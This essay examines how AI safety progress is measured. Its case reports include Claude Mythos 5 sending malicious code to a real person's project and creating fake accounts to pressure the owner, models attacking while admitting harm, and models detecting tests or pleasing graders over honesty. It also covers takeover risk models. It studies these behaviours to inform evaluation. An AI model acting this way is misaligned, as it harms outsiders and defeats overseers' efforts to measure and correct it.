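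Testers have to replace a test once models reach its limit or have trained on something very similar. The best way to continue a series of results is to run both old and new models on the new test, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. They found no steady improvement. Claude's misbehaviour rate jumped and then fell, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI calls Astra the most aligned model in the world.

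### More work, more chances to fail

A model can misbehave less often and still cause more harm, because harm also depends on *exposure*: how many actions a system takes, with what access, and how much damage a failure could do. In a simple form,

expected harm = misbehavior per action × actions per task × number of tasks × average harm per failure

Suppose a company's new model misbehaves a quarter as often per action as last year's model, but people now give it tasks that take ten times as many actions.

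| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior per action | 0.04% | 0.01% | 4 times lower |
| Actions per task | 50 | 500 | 10 times higher |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 2 | 5 | 2.5 times higher |

The company can truthfully report a fourfold improvement in the rate per action, while its customers see failures in their tasks 2.5 times as often. If customers also give the model twice as many tasks, and each failure does three times as much damage because the model has access to more important systems, expected harm rises fifteenfold. The rate per action would have had to fall by a factor of 60 to keep expected harm constant.

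The tenfold increase is an assumption. METR's time horizons have been growing about that fast, but a task that takes a person ten times as long doesn't necessarily take an AI agent ten times as many actions. Failures also cluster, so fewer tasks go wrong than the average suggests, but those tasks go more badly wrong. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the Institute found 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 test runs in July 2026, all in 10 of the runs.

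Anthropic has acknowledged that a better-aligned model can pose more risk. In its system card for Mythos Preview, quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin but believed that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic partly attributed this risk to people using Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, and to its skill in software and security, which made it better at getting around restrictions.

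Later in the year, while the measured rates were falling, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports the change and attributes it to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Mythos 5.1 tried to send malicious code in only 0.3% of the Institute's runs.

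### Replaying the July incident

One of those incidents happened at the Institute itself. In July 2026 its staff gave Claude Mythos 5 and other models hacking exercises on simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off and with open internet access, which is no longer standard in its cyber testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst one, the model treated a stranger's software project as part of the exercise, submitted malicious code to it, and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept the code. The owner never did, and the Institute found no real harm.

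Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the worst run without internet access, using an AI simulator to supply the results of each action. They restarted the task just before the attack from a summary of the model's work so far, which they edited to add evidence that the owner was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person and break the rules, but it still attacked. Even with 16 edits, it continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

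Observing a model's behaviour is much more reliable than asking it how it should behave. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

The 100 new scenarios tested whether the problem went beyond one unusual run.

| Model | Tried to send malicious code | Main reason given when it stopped short |
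|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

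GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a misbehaviour rate of zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because something got in its way, so its rate may partly reflect a lack of skill. A more capable model with the same inclinations would get past more obstacles and misbehave more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors. Capability can therefore distort misbehaviour rates as it does safety benchmarks, but here it makes the newer model look worse.

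### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the decline in attacks, whereas the Institute cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized the test.

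Some arithmetic helps to narrow this down. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognizes the test, *r* its misbehavior rate in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. Then

observed rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Since *r* can't be below zero, *u* can be at most the observed rate divided by (1 − *a*). Opus 5 had an observed rate of 1%, which leaves these possibilities:

| Share of runs in which the model recognizes the test | Highest possible rate in the other runs |
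|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

Recognition could account for the whole drop from 60% to 1% only if Opus 5 recognized the test in more than 98% of runs and never attacked in those runs. If it recognized the test in 80% of runs, it attacked in at most 5% of the others, which is still far below Mythos 5's rate.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows the true value of *a*, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of cases, though it had raised the idea unprompted in 2%. Second, the runs in which a model suspects nothing may also be the least tempting ones. If so, a low misbehaviour rate in those runs is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a tempting situation it believed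 to be real.

Newer models did misbehave less in these scenarios, and recognition of the tests would have to be almost universal to explain the whole drop. But the results don't provide a misbehavior rate for ordinary use. The newer models may have learned to respect limits in general, or mainly in situations that resemble a test, and alignment training often generalizes poorly.

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for a different kind of suspicion, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. A model may attack because it believes its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the others in less than 10%. Astra's 32% may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets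 were real, and in the July incident Mythos 5 wrote that its target, a real person, was simulated.

### What recognition changes

Several companies' models can recognize tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

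Anthropic has published a short series of figures on evaluation awareness in its models. Its investigators use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how clearly this affected what the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the investigators could connect the recognition to a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the share of audit transcripts with such a score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

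Telling a model that it is being tested can show whether its behavior depends on knowing this. peralice added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single obvious trap, but it suggests that Fable 5.2 may cheat less when it recognizes a test. On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but away from recognizable traps it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much.

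An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models behaved in tests and in similar situations during real use. In each situation, a model working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Surprisingly, all six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

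In a follow-up experiment, telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and false descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed roughly what the benchmark measured, as well as that it was a benchmark.

Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's misbehaviour rate. A model that correctly guesses that a test is about honesty may behave better than usual, while one that thinks it is about hacking skill may break a rule it would normally follow. Readers can't correct the misbehaviour rate if a system card gives only the share of transcripts with signs of recognition. They would also need the misbehaviour rates with and without recognition, or the difference in rates between tests and real use.

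### Learning what the grader wants

A model might behave well in tests because its training taught it to work out what graders reward. In reinforcement learning, a *grader* is an automated process that scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that shares the developer's aims behaves the same way as one that only seeks high scores, so a misbehavior rate can't distinguish them.

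Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each side wanted, so they gave the models no examples of an AI obeying its grader to imitate.

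Putting these preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but that often makes models suspect they are being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Beliefs learned from training documents are less likely to raise this suspicion.

The researchers also had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences. When they changed only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that believed graders liked a certain style of code might then use that style to please the user.

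In the main honesty test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Both rows fit the explanation that training made the model much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. A tester who saw only the first row would conclude that training had made the model more honest, since it broke its promise less than half as often, and a tester who saw only the second would conclude the opposite. If models assume that safety tests reward good behavior, more training of this kind could lower their misbehavior rates while making their good behavior more dependent on believing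 that someone is grading it.

Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in harmless choices of coding style, where the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws. The models' sensitivity to conflicts that didn't involve the grader stayed about the same. When the researchers deliberately trained a model to please a particular party, the method correctly identified that party.

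These results come from one training run of a model that is now far behind the best models, and the strength of the trend varied across tests. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked. The study shows that the training it examined *can* teach a model to follow its grader, but not how much of the improvement reported in any current system card comes from models learning to do so.

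### Counting incidents in use

Records of what goes wrong outside tests avoid some of these problems, because a model in real use has less reason to think that someone is grading it. But raw counts are even harder to interpret than misbehavior rates. Stanford HAI's AI Index lists 233 AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Such a number is the product of four others:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share that people notice × share that they report

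If AI use doubled in 2025 and people noticed and reported the same share of incidents as before, incidents per use fell by 22%. If the reported share also doubled, they fell by 61%. If use grew by only 20% and the reported share stayed the same, they rose by about 30%. The incident count is consistent with all three cases, and it includes both misbehavior by AI systems and harm caused by people misusing them.

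Counts from a single company depend even more on its willingness to publish. OpenAI began disclosing cases of misbehavior by its own models in 2026. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) covers one batch. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. The models may have behaved worse in those two months, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly. A competitor that has published no cases might have safer models, or might not have looked. Treating these counts as a measure of safety gives companies a reason to stop publishing.

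A misbehaviour rate depends as much on which transcripts are counted as on how many incidents are found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, from many kinds of testing and training, found the same four incidents, or 1 in 120 million, and no others as severe.

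These rates differ by a factor of more than two thousand because their denominators differ, not because the models behaved differently. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything, so they belong in the denominator only when measuring the rate across all of Anthropic's testing and training. Four incidents are also too few to reveal a trend. If incidents occur at random, a company that finds four in one year could have a long-run average of anywhere from about one to ten a year.

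A useful rate would divide the number of incidents above a fixed severity by the number of times the model had the access to cause one. For an agent that manages a company's servers, the divisor might be the number of tasks in which it could have deleted data. The company would need to apply the same search method to a random sample of transcripts each month, and rerun any improved method on old transcripts. Otherwise, better detection would look like worse behaviour. The company could also hide known cases in the sample to estimate how many the search misses. Incidents should be dated by when they happened, because discovery can take a long time. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August.

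OpenAI has moved partway toward such a measure by using a new model to replay about 1.3 million past conversations before its release, to predict how often it will misbehave in use. The predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to detect a large change between models. However, the method can't detect behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and behavior half that common would still occur 2,500 times in a billion messages.

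## Estimating how much risk a month of safety research removes

Safety and capability have no common unit yet, but risk could serve as one. If researchers knew how much each gain in capability raises the chance of a catastrophe, and how much a month of safety research lowers it, they could compare the two effects.

Nobody knows how much a month of safety research lowers the risk from AI, but in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what would follow from different values. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger below a fixed level and that development will never run more than a year late.

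### Adding up hazard

The *hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time, which probabilities do not: two months that each carry a 60% risk don't make a risk of 120%. If *H* is the *cumulative hazard*, meaning the total over all the months, the probability of catastrophe is

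P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, *H*, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. If the probability is 75%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, e^(−*H*), is 1/4, so *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving that cumulative hazard would lower the probability to 50%, and halving it again would lower it to 29%.

Hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At a constant hazard of 2.8 a month, catastrophe would be about 94% likely within one month.

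Gan divides hazard into two kinds. *State hazard* comes from using a model of a given capability, so it builds up for as long as the model is in use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds:

hazard = hazard without safety research × e^(−S)

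Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to *S* halves the hazard, so capability and safety can be measured in the same unit, a factor of two in the hazard. Safety research keeps pace if it halves the hazard as many times as more capable models double it.

### How fast knowledge grows

In the model, the stock of safety knowledge grows each month by

a × 0.086 × y

Here *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumed value, so it is 0.5 if research works half as well as assumed. In the table, *a* is 1. The multiplier *y* depends on the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety research. The usual share is 5%.

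| Computing power used for safety research | Multiplier *y* | Later hazard removed per month | Time to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.3% | 8.0 months |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17.0% | 3.7 months |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% | 2.9 months |

Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing, because companies also learn by studying the models they already run. The other half grows with the square root of research's share of computing power. Under these assumptions, giving research all the computing power, 20 times its usual share, makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

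### Gan's scenario

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by a group that forecasts AI development. It covers the period between the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding and the arrival of one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group supposes, "for the sake of example", that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the takeover risk might fall to about 40%. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

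Gan derives the 0.086 from these guesses by treating the capped-risk regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% risk to 0.511. The year of waiting accounts for 0.018 of that 0.511, which leaves 0.493 for the development that follows. The year of research must therefore multiply later hazard by 0.493/1.386, or 0.356. That equals e^(−1.03), and dividing 1.03 by 12 months gives 0.086 a month.

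At full speed, safety research in this scenario falls far behind. Without any safety research, the monthly hazard would double roughly ten times in 18 months, from 0.0047 to about 5.6. Research at the usual share halves that final figure a little more than twice, to 1.2, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe in a single month.

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the total hazard below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Operating the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month.

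| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction needed | 2.82 / 0.0492 | About 57-fold |
| The same in halvings | log₂ 57 | 5.8 |
| Time needed with all computing on safety | 5.8 × 2.9 months | About 17 months |
| Time allowed | 18 months + 12 months of delay | 30 months |
| Lowest productivity that could work | 17.2 / 30 | 0.57 of the assumed value |

If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the 5.8 halvings take 34 months and no plan can keep both promises. Even a productivity of 0.57 might not be enough, because the calculation leaves out step hazard and assumes all the computing power goes to safety, leaving none for building the final model.

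Gan describes a plan that would work at a productivity of 0.69. A company spends a year on nothing but safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule, one year late. Computing power quadruples during the delay, so capability research needs only an eighth of it throughout, instead of the usual half, and safety research gets the rest. The plan carries an 8% risk of catastrophe and leaves customers without service for 30 months. Gan leaves open whether any plan could succeed at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

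### What the numbers rest on

All of this follows from the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan says are not estimates. Nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

The assumed productivity of 0.086 is sensitive to a guess about how much a pause would help. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), varies that guess and gets values from 0.060 to 0.117. By the calculation above, 0.060 corresponds to a pause that leaves a risk of about 50%, instead of 40%, and 0.117 to one that leaves about 30%. With all computing on safety, halving the risk would take 4.2 months at the lower value and 2.2 months at the higher.

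The minimum productivity depends little on the 75% starting risk. Gan notes that a group of forecasters put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Starting from any of these figures still gives a minimum of 0.57, as long as the pause cuts hazard in the same proportion and the regulator lowers the ceiling to match. Another companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), pairs a 25% risk at full speed with 10% under the capped-risk regime, which implies almost the same productivity as going from 75% to 40%.

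The choice of ceiling matters more. Gan set it at the level where one slowdown rule would use exactly the year available, so it is not an independent standard of acceptable risk. A ceiling ten times lower would add about 10 months of research and raise the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.90.

The assumption that research can keep halving the hazard is also doubtful. Real dangers probably come from several kinds of failure, and research on one may do nothing about another. If 2% of the final model's hazard came from failures that the research didn't address, completely solving the rest would reduce the total only 50-fold, which is less than the scenario requires. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the final model arrives, for example because an expert-level AI that is still under control could help align its successors.

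### Whether safety progress accumulates

In the basic version of the model, safety knowledge about today's systems protects later systems as well as it protects today's. When people argue over the value of partial progress, they disagree about this *carry-over* of safety knowledge.

Suppose each generation of models doubles the hazard, and in the same time researchers add enough protection to halve it. The remaining hazard then depends on how much of the earlier protection still works on each new generation.

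| Protection that survives each generation | Halvings after 2 generations | Halvings after 10 generations | Upper limit | Hazard after 10 generations, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10 | None | The same |
| 80% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5 | 46 times higher |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 256 times higher |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 512 times higher |

If all of the protection carries over from one generation to the next, steady research offsets steady growth in capability for as long as both continue. If only half carries over, the accumulated protection levels off at two halvings of the hazard, while growth in capability keeps doubling the hazard. Each generation's hazard is then about what it would have been two generations earlier without any research. Doubling the research effort would double this delay to four generations.

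Boaz Barak's view that alignment will come from many rounds of experiment, each improving on the last, assumes high carry-over. So does the argument of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster can change, depending on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. No one can remove the risks entirely, he writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He also expects safety methods to spread, because other companies can adopt them after publication.

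Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite position. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would require "many years of slowdown", and that the main goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". On this view, partial progress is useful mainly if it leads to that knowledge before anyone builds such a system.

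Lifland's position doesn't require low carry-over, because someone who thought safety research was simply slow would reach the same conclusion even if its results never went out of date. Barak's critics are more clearly talking about carry-over when they claim that methods that work now will stop working once models can outwit the people who check them.

That claim also differs from Gan's version of knowledge loss, in which protection fades steadily as capability rises. The critics expect a more sudden loss. A method could keep all its value for five generations and lose nearly all of it in the sixth, so a good record through the fifth would give little assurance about the next. I don't think fitting a smoother curve to results from current models can settle this disagreement.

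### The scenario with weaker carry-over

Gan also runs the scenario with knowledge that loses value. If *d* is the rate of loss and capability rises by *ΔF*, the share of earlier knowledge that survives is

e^(−d × ΔF)

Capability runs from 0 at the start of the scenario to 1 at the end, so if *d* is ln 2, half the knowledge from the start survives to the final model.

Losing half the knowledge removes much more than half the benefit. At the assumed productivity, a year with all computing devoted to safety research adds 2.83 to *S*, which lowers later hazard by a factor of 17. If only half of that knowledge survives, the final model's hazard falls by a factor of 4, and if a quarter survives, by a factor of 2.

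The plan to spend a year on safety research and then follow the original schedule is especially vulnerable because it relies on knowledge from the weakest model. If all of that knowledge carries over, the plan works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. If only half carries over, the threshold rises to 1.07, so the plan would fail even if research were as productive as assumed. In this comparison, Gan rescales the hazards so that full-speed development still carries a 75% risk.

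A 12-month pause at the start would still help, with the computing power for capability research going to safety research instead. In Gan's analysis, this lowers the risk from 75% to 15% with full carry-over, and to about 31% with half carry-over.

Weaker carry-over can also delay the best time to pause. With full carry-over, it is best to pause immediately, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario. If research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time is about nine months in, but waiting until then only lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%.

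Slowing down adds some risk of its own, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, one of the slowdown rules that Gan tests would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Slowing down therefore makes sense only if something useful happens in the extra time.

### What data could show carry-over

Gan concludes that regulators need to know how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models. Researchers could start on carry-over by taking a safety method developed for one model and applying it, unchanged, to later ones. For each model, they would compare the failure rate with and without the method:

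protection = log₂(failure rate without the method / failure rate with it)

Suppose a method lowers one model's rate of deception from 16% to 1%, which is four halvings, and lowers the next model's rate from 16% to 4%, which is two. Half the protection has carried over, counted in halvings. Someone who compared percentage points would conclude that 80% had carried over, because the method removed 15 points from the first model's rate and 12 from the second's.

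Repeating the test over several generations would show whether protection fades steadily or collapses. Some methods will still work when the study ends, and the survival analysis that testers use for safeguards can handle those cases. Researchers should choose the methods in advance, because people are more likely to keep studying the ones that still work.

Outsiders could run such tests on several past generations of open-weight models at once. Only the companies can properly test the leading commercial models, because they build many old methods into their standard training.

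The report by Chen and colleagues on automated safety research gives a little evidence that safety research stays useful as models advance. The gains it describes mostly held on models up to 4.7 times as large, but those models were still small, and the test didn't span several generations of development. On the other hand, auditing methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning are probably somewhat less useful on Claude Mythos 5.2 than on earlier models.

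A method can also fail while most of the knowledge behind it remains useful. If researchers needed ten weeks to develop a monitoring tool and two weeks to repair it for the next model, their existing knowledge saved them eight weeks. Gan's *S* stands for knowledge, so repair time may be a better guide to it than the performance of the unchanged tool, though a useful study would record both.

### Why nobody can measure the hazard directly

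Even a good measurement of carry-over would cover only failures that testers can observe, such as deception in a simulated task. Researchers can't check whether the chance of catastrophe falls in the same proportion as these failures.

Even if the hazard were constant, it would take about 61 months without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that it was below Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month. The scenario lasts at most 30 months, and the hazard changes with every new model.

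Measuring the effect of research would be even harder. By a standard formula for planning medical trials, a study needs about 65 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that halves the hazard. Here each event would be a catastrophe, and the first would end the study. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about regulation: "post-hoc evaluations don't work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". It therefore wants assessors to estimate risk in advance, though it acknowledges that their estimates would be subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors.

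Less serious incidents are more common and could serve as a substitute:

hazard = serious incidents per month × chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe

Safety research that halves the number of incidents halves the hazard only if the chance that each one escalates stays the same. More capable models could raise that chance, so a company could report fewer incidents every year while the hazard rose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did little economic damage, but he believes that equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

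### Are current models better to learn from?

Amodei also argues in his September essay that safety research has become much more productive. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deception or hacking. He likens trying to solve the alignment problems of powerful AI with them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

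Researchers plausibly learn more from models that deceive and exploit loopholes than from models that can't. For example, the experiments on grader-seeking and on attacks against outsiders would have been hard to do with 2023 models. But Amodei gives no figure for how much more researchers learn, and Gan calls the argument a reason for optimism that a regulator can't rely on.

Amodei's comparison also raises a problem for his own conclusion. If models from 2023 were too different from today's to teach researchers much about them, today's models may be too different from those of 2028. His plan requires research to be productive now and its results to carry over to later models. He could reply that current models already have the important traits, including the ability to act on their own and to deceive, and that future models will have more of the same. That may be true, but the success of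 research on current models isn't evidence that its results will carry over.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a related objection to Amodei's second essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that, leaving aside economic and social effects, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can also make the risk from much more powerful systems acceptable.

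The AI Futures Project agrees with Amodei that smarter models make safety research more productive, but it wants most of the extra time to come later, when the models are more useful for the research and moving too fast is more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a threefold rise in productivity doesn't justify waiting unless early knowledge also becomes less useful over time. The group's preference for a later slowdown therefore depends on productivity rising more than threefold, on early knowledge losing its usefulness, or on dangers that Gan's model leaves out.

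Lifland disagrees that a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary, so he thinks getting the risk very low would probably require an international agreement.

Gan's formulas show how much this disagreement could depend on the research effort. A target of 5% is still far from "very small". Under the assumptions that gave the 40% figure, reaching it would require a pause at the start of about 47 months if safety research kept its usual 5% of computing power, or about 15 months if it got all the computing power. If research were half as productive as assumed, those 15 months would become 32, and any loss of knowledge between generations would lengthen the pause further.

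## Comparing how much AI speeds up safety and capability research

AI models already do part of the research behind their successors, and AI companies plan to use them for much of their safety research too. Once AI does most of the work in both fields, the size of each team will matter less than how much AI speeds up its work. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety research can fall behind even as it speeds up.

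### Five times as fast against twice as fast

Suppose that without AI, the research for each new level of capability and the safety work for that level each take 30 months, so they finish together. Now suppose AI makes capability research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast.

| Level of capability | Model ready | Safety work ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |
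| Second | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| Third | Month 18 | Month 45 | 27 months |

Although the safety team now works twice as fast, the first model must either wait nine months or go into use without the safety work it needs. The delay grows with every level. If AI had sped up both kinds of research fivefold, both would have finished in month 6. The gap therefore depends on the *relative speed-up*, which is the speed-up of capability research divided by that of safety research. In this example, it is 2.5.

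A company could try to compensate by getting 2.5 times as much out of its safety research in some other way. In Gan's model, where extra computing power has diminishing returns, this would require raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 80%, which would also slow capability research.

The two speed-ups can differ because AI can take over more of the work in one field than in the other. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

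overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did a share *p* of the work, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − *p*), even if AI did its share instantly. If AI could instantly do 80% of capability research but only 50% of safety research, capability research would go five times as fast and safety research twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to programming at Anthropic, where faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if the other work is a strict bottleneck. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modeling assumptions.

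### Tasks with a score and tasks that need judgment

How much research AI can take over depends partly on whether people can check the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. For example, if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior, researchers will find it hard to tell whether safety is improving. The paper has no data on this possibility.

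In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. He calls the rest "conceptual alignment research", which people have to evaluate mainly by thinking through the arguments. The easiest tasks to check are "number-go-up" tasks, where a single score measures success.

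| Safety research task | How to check the result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model resist a fixed set of jailbreaks | Count the attacks that succeed | Score |
| Finding a planted flaw in an auditing game | Compare the answer with the known flaw | Score |
| Training a strong model on a weak model's labels | Test it on questions with known answers | Score |
| Explaining a surprising experimental result | Run more experiments and interpret them | Some of each |
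| Predicting whether a method will work on smarter models | Argue from theory and past cases until those models exist | Judgment |
| Choosing which threats to study and how to measure them | Compare arguments | Judgment |
| Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release | Weigh incomplete evidence | Judgment |

A single task can include both types. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that when an AI reviews a paper, the author can usually verify that something it names is missing, but can't verify a finding that nothing is missing. The same is true when an AI agent audits another model for flaws.

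Capability research also requires judgment, for example in choosing which ideas to try. But developers can test fairly directly whether the finished model is more capable, whereas the final result of safety research is hard to check. In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be "inherently easier to automate".

AI could still produce a great deal of judgment-based safety work quickly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could lead to convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the AI agents aren't attempting sabotage, because people can't reliably spot the mistakes. The number of safety reports a team writes could then grow much faster than its knowledge of safety.

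### What companies could record

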